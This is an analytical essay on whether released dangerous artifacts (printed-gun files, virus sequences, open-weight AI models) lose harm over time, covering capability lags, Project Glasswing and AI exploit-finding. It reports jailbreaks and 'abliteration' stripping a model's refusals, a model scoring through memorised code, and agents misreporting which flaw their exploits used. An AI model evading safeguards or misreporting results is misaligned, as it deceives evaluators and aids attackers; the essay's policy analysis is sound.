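New York's figures show why printed guns need to be counted separately from other homemade guns. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that police seized 199 "ghost guns", untraceable homemade firearms, between January and 10 August 2026, down from 304 in the same period of 2024. But the total includes guns assembled from parts bought online, and police said they were still finding more printed ones.

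Europe has less data on printed guns. In its *EU-SOCTA 2025* (2025), the police agency Europol expects technology to increase the number of printed and counterfeit firearms. But the European Commission did not propose until February 2026 that member states record a minimum set of details about every gun they seize, such as its model and type, according to Euronews (2026).

These figures show that printed guns as a group have not fallen out of use. They are weaker evidence about any one file, because a new design can add to the total while an older one is abandoned. The argument that the Liberator file never expires is based mainly on how it works, since so few of the recorded cases involved fully printed guns.

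### Most known cases involve possession

Of the 186 cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected, 164 were seizures in which nobody was reported to have fired a printed gun. Only eight involved a shot, including accidents and shots that injured nobody. In two of the eight, the printed item was a part that made a factory-made gun fire automatically.

The rest were four offers for sale, three buybacks (where people hand in guns without punishment and sometimes for a reward), and seven other cases. One person claimed to have earned $21,000 in gift cards at a buyback by handing in printed guns and parts made from about $50 of materials. Buyback organisers then changed the rules. A large number of recovered guns therefore does not necessarily mean that many people intended to use them.

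The eight shootings are also an uncertain guide to actual use. Some cases may be missing, because police don't publicise every one and the researchers searched mainly in English, German, Spanish and French. News reports can also overstate use. Early accounts of the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, wrongly said that the attacker had used partly printed guns.

Newer evidence has not changed the overall pattern. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 200 police recoveries over ten years. Cases rose rapidly after 2020, but most involved making, trafficking or possessing printed guns rather than firing them. The institute adds that organised crime groups have not fully replaced conventional guns with printed ones.

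A few uses can still do great harm. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, the suspect in the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, allegedly used a printed gun. By mid-2024, right-wing extremists had been involved in at least 35 incidents with printed guns worldwide. Some chose printed guns because buying a gun legally might have alerted the police.

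The evidence shows a rapid rise in possession and too few recorded uses to measure a trend in harm.

### The same file adds more where guns are scarce

A gun file doesn't stop working with age, but the harm it adds depends on what else is available. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 90% chance of getting an ordinary gun in one country and a 10% chance in another. In either country, the attacker could also try to print one, with a separate 30% chance of success.

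| | Chance of getting a gun without the file | Chance with the file | Added by the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns easy to get | 90% | 93% | 3 points |
| Guns hard to get | 10% | 37% | 27 points |

The file has the same absolute capability in both places, but it adds nine times as much in the second. A proponent of the lead view could use this result to argue that a printed gun matters little where shops sell better ones. But the result is an average, and there are exceptions, such as someone who would fail a background check.

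The United States and the United Kingdom are near opposite extremes among rich countries in gun supply. *Firearms in the UK*, by the British security think tank RUSI, gives 14,542 gun homicides in the United States in 2016–17 and 32 in the UK. The American rate per person was about 90 times higher. But the study by Schaufelbühl and colleagues contains 70 cases of printed guns from the United States and ten from Great Britain, or roughly 0.02 and 0.015 cases per 100,000 people. Printed guns are therefore much more prominent in Britain relative to the amount of gun violence.

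This is weak evidence that gun files are more useful where guns are scarce. There are only ten cases, and a printed gun is more likely to make the news in a country where any gun is unusual.

Many British criminals would like a gun but lack the contacts or money to get one, according to the National Crime Agency (2026), which explains why people might want the files. Criminals most often use firearms to make threats, and some who threaten to use a gun don't have one. England and Wales recorded 4,851 firearms offences in the year to September 2025, the lowest number since current recording practices began in 2003.

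So far there is little sign that 3D printing has filled the gap. RUSI counted 17 British cases in 2022, some involving only parts. Police Scotland's *Freedom of Information Response* (2025) lists two recoveries in 2023 and none in any other year from 2020 to mid-2025, even though its count would have included toys and imitations. The National Crime Agency says criminals used more counterfeit firearms when converted blank-firing guns became harder to find. Britain also tightly controls ammunition, which a gun file does not supply.

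The British government has tried to reduce the number of people who keep the files. In *Firearms*, a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) described a new offence, not yet in force, of possessing or supplying templates for printed guns. She also said that the national crime statistics do not record offences with printed guns separately, so it will be hard to tell whether the law works. The police do catch some people before they can use a gun. In one case, National Crime Agency officers raided a man's home when he was about 15 minutes from finishing one.

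War can leave one side short of guns even in a country full of them. Schaufelbühl and colleagues cite reports that anti-government forces in Myanmar used the FGC-9, a design that would be of little use to an army with a normal supply of rifles.

### Two disputes over published viruses

A virus's genetic sequence is the order of the chemical "letters" that make up its genes. The sequence itself cannot infect anyone, and turning it into a virus takes genetic material, a laboratory and considerable skill. The danger of publishing a sequence therefore depends heavily on how hard those are to get.

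In October 2005, US scientists published in *Nature* the last part of the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. In the same week, *Science* published a study in which researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the virus and tested it in animals.

The US government had first asked a new advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review the work, and the panel voted unanimously in favour of publishing it. Supporters argued that researchers could learn why the 1918 strain was so deadly, recognise similar features in new strains and test whether drugs and vaccines worked against them. Only a few laboratories could have done this if the sequence had stayed secret.

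The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy attacked the decision in the *New York Times*. They compared the sequence to the design of a weapon of mass destruction and wanted access limited to scientists who had passed security checks. They also called for a large programme to develop defences against new viruses.

The second dispute was about horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to cause serious disease in people. In January 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made the virus from commercially produced DNA. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and a company with an interest in that vaccine paid for the work.

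Critics feared that the horsepox paper would make it easier to bring back smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. They also doubted that a new vaccine justified the risk when others already existed. Evans replied that scientists had known for years that this kind of synthesis was possible, since another team had made poliovirus from its sequence in 2002. The journal's review committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

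His reply is, in effect, that others would have acquired the knowledge without the publication. This is persuasive for the bare fact that synthesis was possible, but less so for practical detail, because knowing that something can be done is not the same as having a worked example. Shevlane and Dafoe would also object if he meant only that another team would eventually have published.

Nobody is known to have used either publication in an attack. That is reassuring, but such attacks would be rare anyway, so their absence cannot show whether the chance of one has risen.

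### Cheaper DNA and the screening of orders

The price of made-to-order genes fell from roughly ten dollars a letter around 2000 to about ten cents by the late 2010s, halving every two and a half to three years. The 1918 sequence did not change after 2005, but more people could afford the material needed to use it.

Few of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core laboratory tasks, so money was not the only obstacle. Cheap DNA therefore mainly helps people who already have the training, and the number of capable users has probably risen much more slowly than the price has fallen.

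Even slow growth matters over a long period. If harmful value doubled every five years and nothing counteracted it, the first five years would account for less than 2% of the harm over thirty. The 2005 panel had to judge a permanent release, so anyone who considered only that year's laboratories and prices would have missed most of the risk.

Screening DNA orders is the main way to make published pathogen sequences harder to misuse. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before they ship it. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to do this under common rules, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 rules in May 2025.

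If screening stops 90% of dangerous orders while the number of capable users keeps doubling every five years, harmful value drops to a tenth of its previous level, then takes almost 17 years to return to that level. Screening must keep improving to hold the risk down for longer.

The 90% figure is also based on the assumption that attackers ignore whether a supplier screens orders. A careful attacker would look for one that doesn't, so a rule that covers most of the market could stop far less than most of the danger. This is the argument for making screening compulsory and coordinating it between countries.

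### What makes an artifact decay, persist or gain value

Harmful value is the product of three factors, so their proportional rates of change add up. If patching halves an exploit's chance of success every month while the number of attackers doubles every six months, a year brings twelve halvings and two doublings, and the exploit's harmful value halves ten times overall. If nobody can change the target, no such decline offsets growth in the number of users.

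| Artifact | Can defenders change the target? | What else does the user need? | Likely course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a program that updates itself | Yes, within weeks | Little | Decays quickly |
| Exploit for equipment without support | Only by replacing or disconnecting it | Little | Persists for years |
| Gun file | No | A printer, materials, ammunition and sometimes other parts | Persists, and adds most where guns are scarce |
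| Virus sequence | Partly, with vaccines | DNA, a laboratory and skill | Can rise as DNA gets cheaper, unless screening or lack of skill prevents it |

The third column matters most when the answer in the second is no. Defenders who cannot repair the target can still restrict something the user has to buy, as DNA suppliers do when they refuse an order. This is harder with printed guns because printers and plastic have many harmless uses. Ammunition has few, and a country that controls it can limit what people do with a gun file it cannot recall.

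## Whether a stronger model makes an older open model less dangerous

When a better AI model is released, people switch to it, much as they switched from the Liberator to the FGC-9, but the older files still work as well as they did when they were released.

People who call an open model obsolete may be comparing it with the best closed models or with other models that anyone can download. If the closed models' safeguards stop an attacker, that attacker has a reason to abandon the old open model only when a better model is available to download.

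The two comparisons can give very different results. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, was then four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to AISI. But it was the best open model at hacking only until Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's weights were due by 27 July, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed on 25 August.

### How far open models trail closed ones

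Most published measurements are of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measures this lag with an index that combines scores from many tests. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests.

| Skill | Open models | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | October 2025 | About 3 months |
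| General ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Hacking, tasks graded by length | GLM-5 | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

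In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models reached each score on the index an average of 3.5 months after closed models did, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The rule for "significantly better" favored open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open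 model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval, and the daily method also counts the wait between releases. For example, if every new open model is three months behind on the day it comes out, and a new one comes out every two months, the gap grows from three months to five before each release, and the daily average is four.

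Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones.

### The lag in hacking

AISI compared models by giving each one five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest tasks suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

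AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

So the published range of four to seven months combines two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it seems to have shortened. But AISI warns that this does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

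Kimi K3 did not match the strongest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published in July, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate how many months these gaps represent.

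GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had announced in April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. On this measure, the lag was four to five months.

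GLM-5.3 was further behind on a broader set of hacking tests than in Anthropic's comparison. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October) reports that it scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The results probably differ mainly because Anthropic's comparison used one benchmark, though Anthropic also competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in how people see open models.

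In November, Wired reported a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a DeepSeek model scored 73% and a restricted OpenAI model 81%. Converting the eight-point difference into a time lag would require knowing when closed models first scored 73%.

### Why the measurements differ

A single open model can lag further behind in some skills than in others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

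The answer also depends on what counts as success. ExploitBench gives credit for progress towards an exploit, which is why Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. An attacker who needs a finished exploit may get little from that progress, so a model can close half of the gap in scores and still be unable to produce one.

A model can also score highly by remembering code from its training. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Such a score may overstate the model's skill with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory makes the measured lag between open and closed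 models less reliable, but does not clearly make it too long or too short.

The lag between open and closed models may differ from the gap between Chinese and American ones, which people sometimes use as a substitute. Chinese developers also make closed models, and American developers publish some open ones. Epoch AI puts the gap between the two countries at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

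All these figures compare what models can do, which may differ from what attackers can get them to do. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the US closed models' safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3. That was the right way to measure ability, but the public versions have safeguards. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests and failed against protected Claude models. They were testing their own company's product, and a determined attacker might use better techniques. But attackers who are stopped by the closed models' safeguards can't use those models in place of GLM-5.3.

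### How long a model keeps its lead

An open model's lead over other open models can be much shorter than its lag behind closed models. Epoch AI's general capability scores give some upper limits on how long that lead lasts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 when it came out on 1 December 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it 57 days later with 148.2, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 another 83 days after that. The uncertainty ranges of consecutive models overlap, so other open models may have matched them even sooner.

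An open model can lead in a dangerous skill without leading in general ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, five points below a Qwen model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. But in OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was slightly ahead of other open models. An estimate of harm therefore needs to use the lead in the dangerous skill, which a general index may not show.

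GLM-5.3 has stayed the best open model for hacking longer than its predecessor did. In mid-October, more than seven weeks after its release, it still led the open models on Epoch's cyber index. Its lead may also have mattered more, since Kimi K3 had completed none of the ExploitBench exploits. A lead is easy to measure afterwards, but knowing its length would be most useful when a developer is deciding whether to publish. At that point, Z.AI could only guess how soon another developer would release a comparable model.

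### Calculating the harm from a release

For someone who holds the lead view, the calculation is:

Harm attributable to a release = harm per year × lead in years

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the first number in 2025. He thought that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. His baseline was a world where nobody published such models and closed models had high-quality safeguards against this use. The estimate covers all such open models together, not the publication of a single one.

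Greenblatt considered the chance of another pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. He thought these models would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. He expected death tolls to vary enormously between pandemics, so a few extreme outcomes could account for much of the total.

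The estimate is contested, and Greenblatt called it very uncertain. It depends heavily on how many people with at least a little competence would try to start a pandemic. Terrorists have seldom used the cheap ways of doing great damage that already exist, which suggests the number is small. Greenblatt replied that even a few attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others. Evidence on whether models help amateurs is also thin, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had too few successes to settle the question.

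If the figure of 100,000 deaths a year is right and a release leads the next open model by an assumed four months, about 33,000 expected deaths are attributable to that release. Epoch's lag is also four months, but it measures how far open models trail closed ones, so it should not go into this formula.

| Lead of the first release | Expected deaths attributable to it | Total expected deaths in the first three years |
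|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 months | 33,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 month | 8,300 | 300,000 |

The total stays the same because attackers can switch to an equally capable model when the lead ends. This assumes that they can use either model equally well and that defences don't improve.

The deaths attributable to each release do not add up to the total either. With a four-month lead, the first release accounts for 33,000 of the 300,000 deaths. A second, equally capable release accounts for none, because the first is already public. As with the deaths from the five asbestos mines, the other 267,000 cannot be attributed to any single release, but none of them would happen if both developers, and everyone after them, held back.

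An expected death toll also differs from the most likely outcome. If the models raise the chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.33 percentage points a year, a four-month lead adds about 0.11 points. In nearly every case, the four months would pass without an attack and people would see no harm from the release, but in about one case in 900, it would lead to 30 million deaths.

Greenblatt thought that open models would help outside researchers make later, more powerful AI systems safer, and that this benefit probably outweighed the 100,000 deaths. He did not conclude that developers should keep such models closed, but he also thought this too uncertain to justify campaigning for such releases.

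### Why an older model may still be enough

A stronger model may add little for an attacker if an older one can already do the job. Suppose an old model breaks into an unpatched server in 90% of attempts and a new one in 95%. Even if everyone switches to the new model, anyone who goes back to the old one loses only five percentage points. On a harder target, the old model might succeed in 0% of attempts and the new one in 12%, so an attacker would need the new one. The fact that attackers have switched to a newer model is therefore weak evidence that the old one has become less dangerous for easy jobs.

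AISI's cost figures suggest that a weaker model can even be the better choice for such jobs. AISI compared costs on tasks that both an open model and the closed model it matched could solve every time. The tasks cost an average of $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the other comparison, the tasks averaged $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The difference matters even more when an attacker can try repeatedly. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times. That would help only if V4-Pro had some chance of success, and on a real network so many attempts might alert the defenders. Attackers may also pay different prices, since AISI ran the open models through other companies' services.

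Average scores make occasional success easy to overlook. Kimi K3 typically stopped about halfway through The Last Ones, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The best closed models were much more reliable, succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten, but an attacker with many similar targets may not need that reliability.

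The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once somebody has given it access. A stronger model does not protect those networks from Kimi K3, but fixing them makes them safer.

People can also switch from an older large model to a smaller one that does the same job. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the best models within a year. After such a switch, the older model matters less, but more people can run its replacement, so total harm may rise.

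### How a published model becomes more useful

A published model can become more dangerous without anyone releasing new weights, because its users can train it further or give it more computing time, better software or newer information. Closed models improve in these ways too, so the open model may stay just as far behind them even as it becomes more capable.

A larger running budget can have a surprisingly big effect. Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to measure models' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With ten million tokens, its horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder.

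Lyptus also found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes about ten months. Giving this model five times as many tokens raised its horizon by as much as those ten months of progress would, and ten months is longer than any lag in the table.

GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and an open one might gain less. Lyptus also got the higher figure by rerunning the failed tasks with more tokens, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. An attacker can use both, so the distinction matters more for explaining the gain than for judging the danger.

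More tokens don't always help. In AISI's network test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble carrying out such a long plan. If the plan's length was the problem, an attacker might get further with the same weights by using software that tracks the plan and splits the work into shorter tasks.

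Further training can raise the limit. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training done after a model's main training run. The ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had a model that could be trained to do much more than its tests showed.

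Few attackers could have realised that potential, because they would have needed data, training methods and computing power comparable to Z.AI's. But one capable group can do the work and publish the result. OpenAI's researchers allowed for this when they fine-tuned gpt-oss before release, but they could test only the training methods they knew about, and a method invented a year later may work better.

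Removing a model's refusals is much easier than adding new skills. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights, to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving its performance on most ordinary tasks. An altered copy can attract new users if somebody publishes it.

A model can also use information that appeared after its release. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public details of a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and of another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention. This cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

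Unlike a single exploit, a model that can write exploits can be used on the next disclosed flaw, so patching one Chrome flaw barely reduces the harm the model can do. The same weights would become much less useful for this kind of attack only if there were fewer new flaws or defenders fixed them faster.

### Whether one release brings the next one forward

The lead calculation treats the date of the next equally capable release as fixed, but the first release may bring that date forward. Other developers can study the published weights, train them further or use the model to produce training data, and competition may push them to publish their own models sooner.

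Suppose an equal model appears four months after the first is released, but would have taken eight months if the first developer had held back. With Greenblatt's estimate, the observed four-month lead gives 33,000 expected deaths. The true figure is about 67,000, because holding back would have kept the capability out of attackers' hands for eight months. The calculation should use the time until an equal model would have appeared without the release, which nobody can observe.

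There is some evidence that published models help other developers. Epoch AI's list of models includes Hermes 2 Theta, which the company Nous Research made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3. Fine-tuning published weights lets a developer make a new model without paying for the original training. But this example doesn't show that publishing Llama 3 made any dangerous capability available sooner.

GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that openness speeds up the next release, because Z.AI built it from the base model of GLM-5.2, which it would have had whether or not it published the weights. To show this effect, researchers would need a case where another developer relied on the published weights or methods and would otherwise have taken longer.

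Releasing an open model could also delay the next one. Greenblatt raised the possibility that open models reduce the profits of the biggest AI companies and so slow investment in new models. A harmful incident with one open model might also lead other developers or governments to keep the next one closed. In those cases the observed lead would overstate the harm from the first release.

The acceleration seems more likely to dominate when a release reveals a new method that competitors can copy than when it repeats what several developers already know how to do. The size of the effect is unknown in either case. A developer that uses the lead view should therefore calculate the harm for several dates on which an equal model might have appeared, not only for the date of the next release.

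## Whether defences improve faster than open models catch up

Patching one flaw does little to reduce the harm that a flaw-finding AI model can do, because whoever runs the model can look for another. The model becomes less dangerous only if there are fewer flaws left for it to find, or if systems withstand attacks despite their flaws.

Past patches can also guide the search for new flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a system that takes old flaws from public records, extracts the pattern behind each one and searches other programs for related mistakes. The security company Trail of Bits found AI models especially effective at this. Its engineers were working for defenders, but an attacker could use an open model in the same way.

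### Using up the flaws that a model can find

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that a particular closed model can find. Defenders get the model first and fix 100 flaws a month, while programmers add 20 new ones. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, it can still find 680 flaws. After seven months it can find 440. Defenders would need twelve and a half months to fix them all. If they fixed only 20 a month, the total would stay at 1,000 however long the open model took to appear.

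Fixing half of the flaws may also protect people much less than it seems to, because an attacker often needs only one. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9% with 1,000 flaws, almost 99% with 440, and about 40% with 50. Most of the benefit therefore comes late, when so few flaws remain that an attacker may find none.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

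Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself, could use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source programs for vulnerabilities. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access at launch. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed in June. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia.

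Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted the flaws that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026 in products from the twelve partners and IBM, and in those from 267 Chinese firms. He then compared how fast the two groups' totals grew, assuming they would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

The firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than this comparison predicted, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Serious flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times the expected number. The increase included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the model found more than the kinds of mistake that make a program crash. Mosk found no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, which makes a long-standing difference in growth a less likely explanation.

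The size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and the Chinese firms they were compared with are smaller and follow stricter disclosure rules. The Chinese firms also had their own AI models, so the comparison measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over other tools. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. That comparison ended in May, before most of the rise in disclosures, because some of the 26 might have gained access in June. Some might also have been among the unnamed organisations given access at launch, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

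The firms' own teams found about 32 flaws a month per firm, up from four, but this accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers. But established researchers who had worked only on the members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached firms that never had the model.

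There is less evidence that Glasswing reduced attacks. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of members' flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to the large firms outside China. The share can fall because defenders publish more flaws that attackers were not using. For example, if attackers use 14 flaws and disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,200, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%, even though attackers still use 14 flaws.

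Mosk's counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they rule out a doubling. The benefit could also come later, since most of the secret exploits attackers used in those months probably predated the launch.

### OpenAI's restricted models and the Linux kernel

OpenAI also gives defenders more capable or less restricted models than the public can use. It planned to give thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams this access, according to TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. In August 2026, days after delaying its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of an older model that refused fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI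 argued that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare" before attackers used such abilities at scale. Toner's case for the adaptation buffer rests on the same idea.

Restrictions meant for attackers also hinder defenders. In an example OpenAI published, a user asked the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 for a test exploit for a known flaw, to check whether a repair had worked. The service flagged the request and suggested applying for verified access. Even approved defenders may not get everything they need. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra refused every task in one exploitation test when used through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for defenders. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, completed 95% of them.

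Some researchers complain that these limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Publishing an equally capable model would remove that disadvantage but would also end the head start of the defenders who already have access. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends partly on how much those defenders are achieving with their head start.

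OpenAI's largest published example is its search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the company's researchers ran it in mid-October:

1. One group of AI agents chose the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user could reach, about 7% of the code.
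2. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated machines, and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours.
4. A last group wrote exploits for the most promising flaws and tested them on machines with standard protections. Exploits for 948 distinct flaws gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploited flaw. An attacker would first need some access to the computer, so these exploits would usually be one step in a longer attack. The agents' reports also needed checking, because human reviewers of an early run found that 20 of 200 supposedly successful exploits used a different flaw from the assigned one.

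OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exploited only 166 flaws with the same testing system. Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* points out that the number rose about fivefold with the newer model even though programmers kept patching the kernel. But a better model can find flaws that an older one would miss, so the result does not show whether the older model had become less dangerous. Running GPT-5.6 Sol again on the patched kernel would be a better test. If it exploited far fewer than 166 flaws, patching would have reduced the harm that a similar open model could do, even while newer models kept finding more.

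Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview in the spring, but GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws by November. Programmers may have added some of those since the spring, and Mythos Preview may have missed the others.

### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

The people who maintain open-source programs, often volunteers, struggled to keep up with the first wave of reports. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of the flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but considered only 1,094 serious.

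Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The number of patches was low partly because most projects were still early in the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public.

Progress was still slow after that period. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records almost five months after the launch. The total had risen to 26,153 findings, but fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The detailed list showed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, or 1.6% of the findings.

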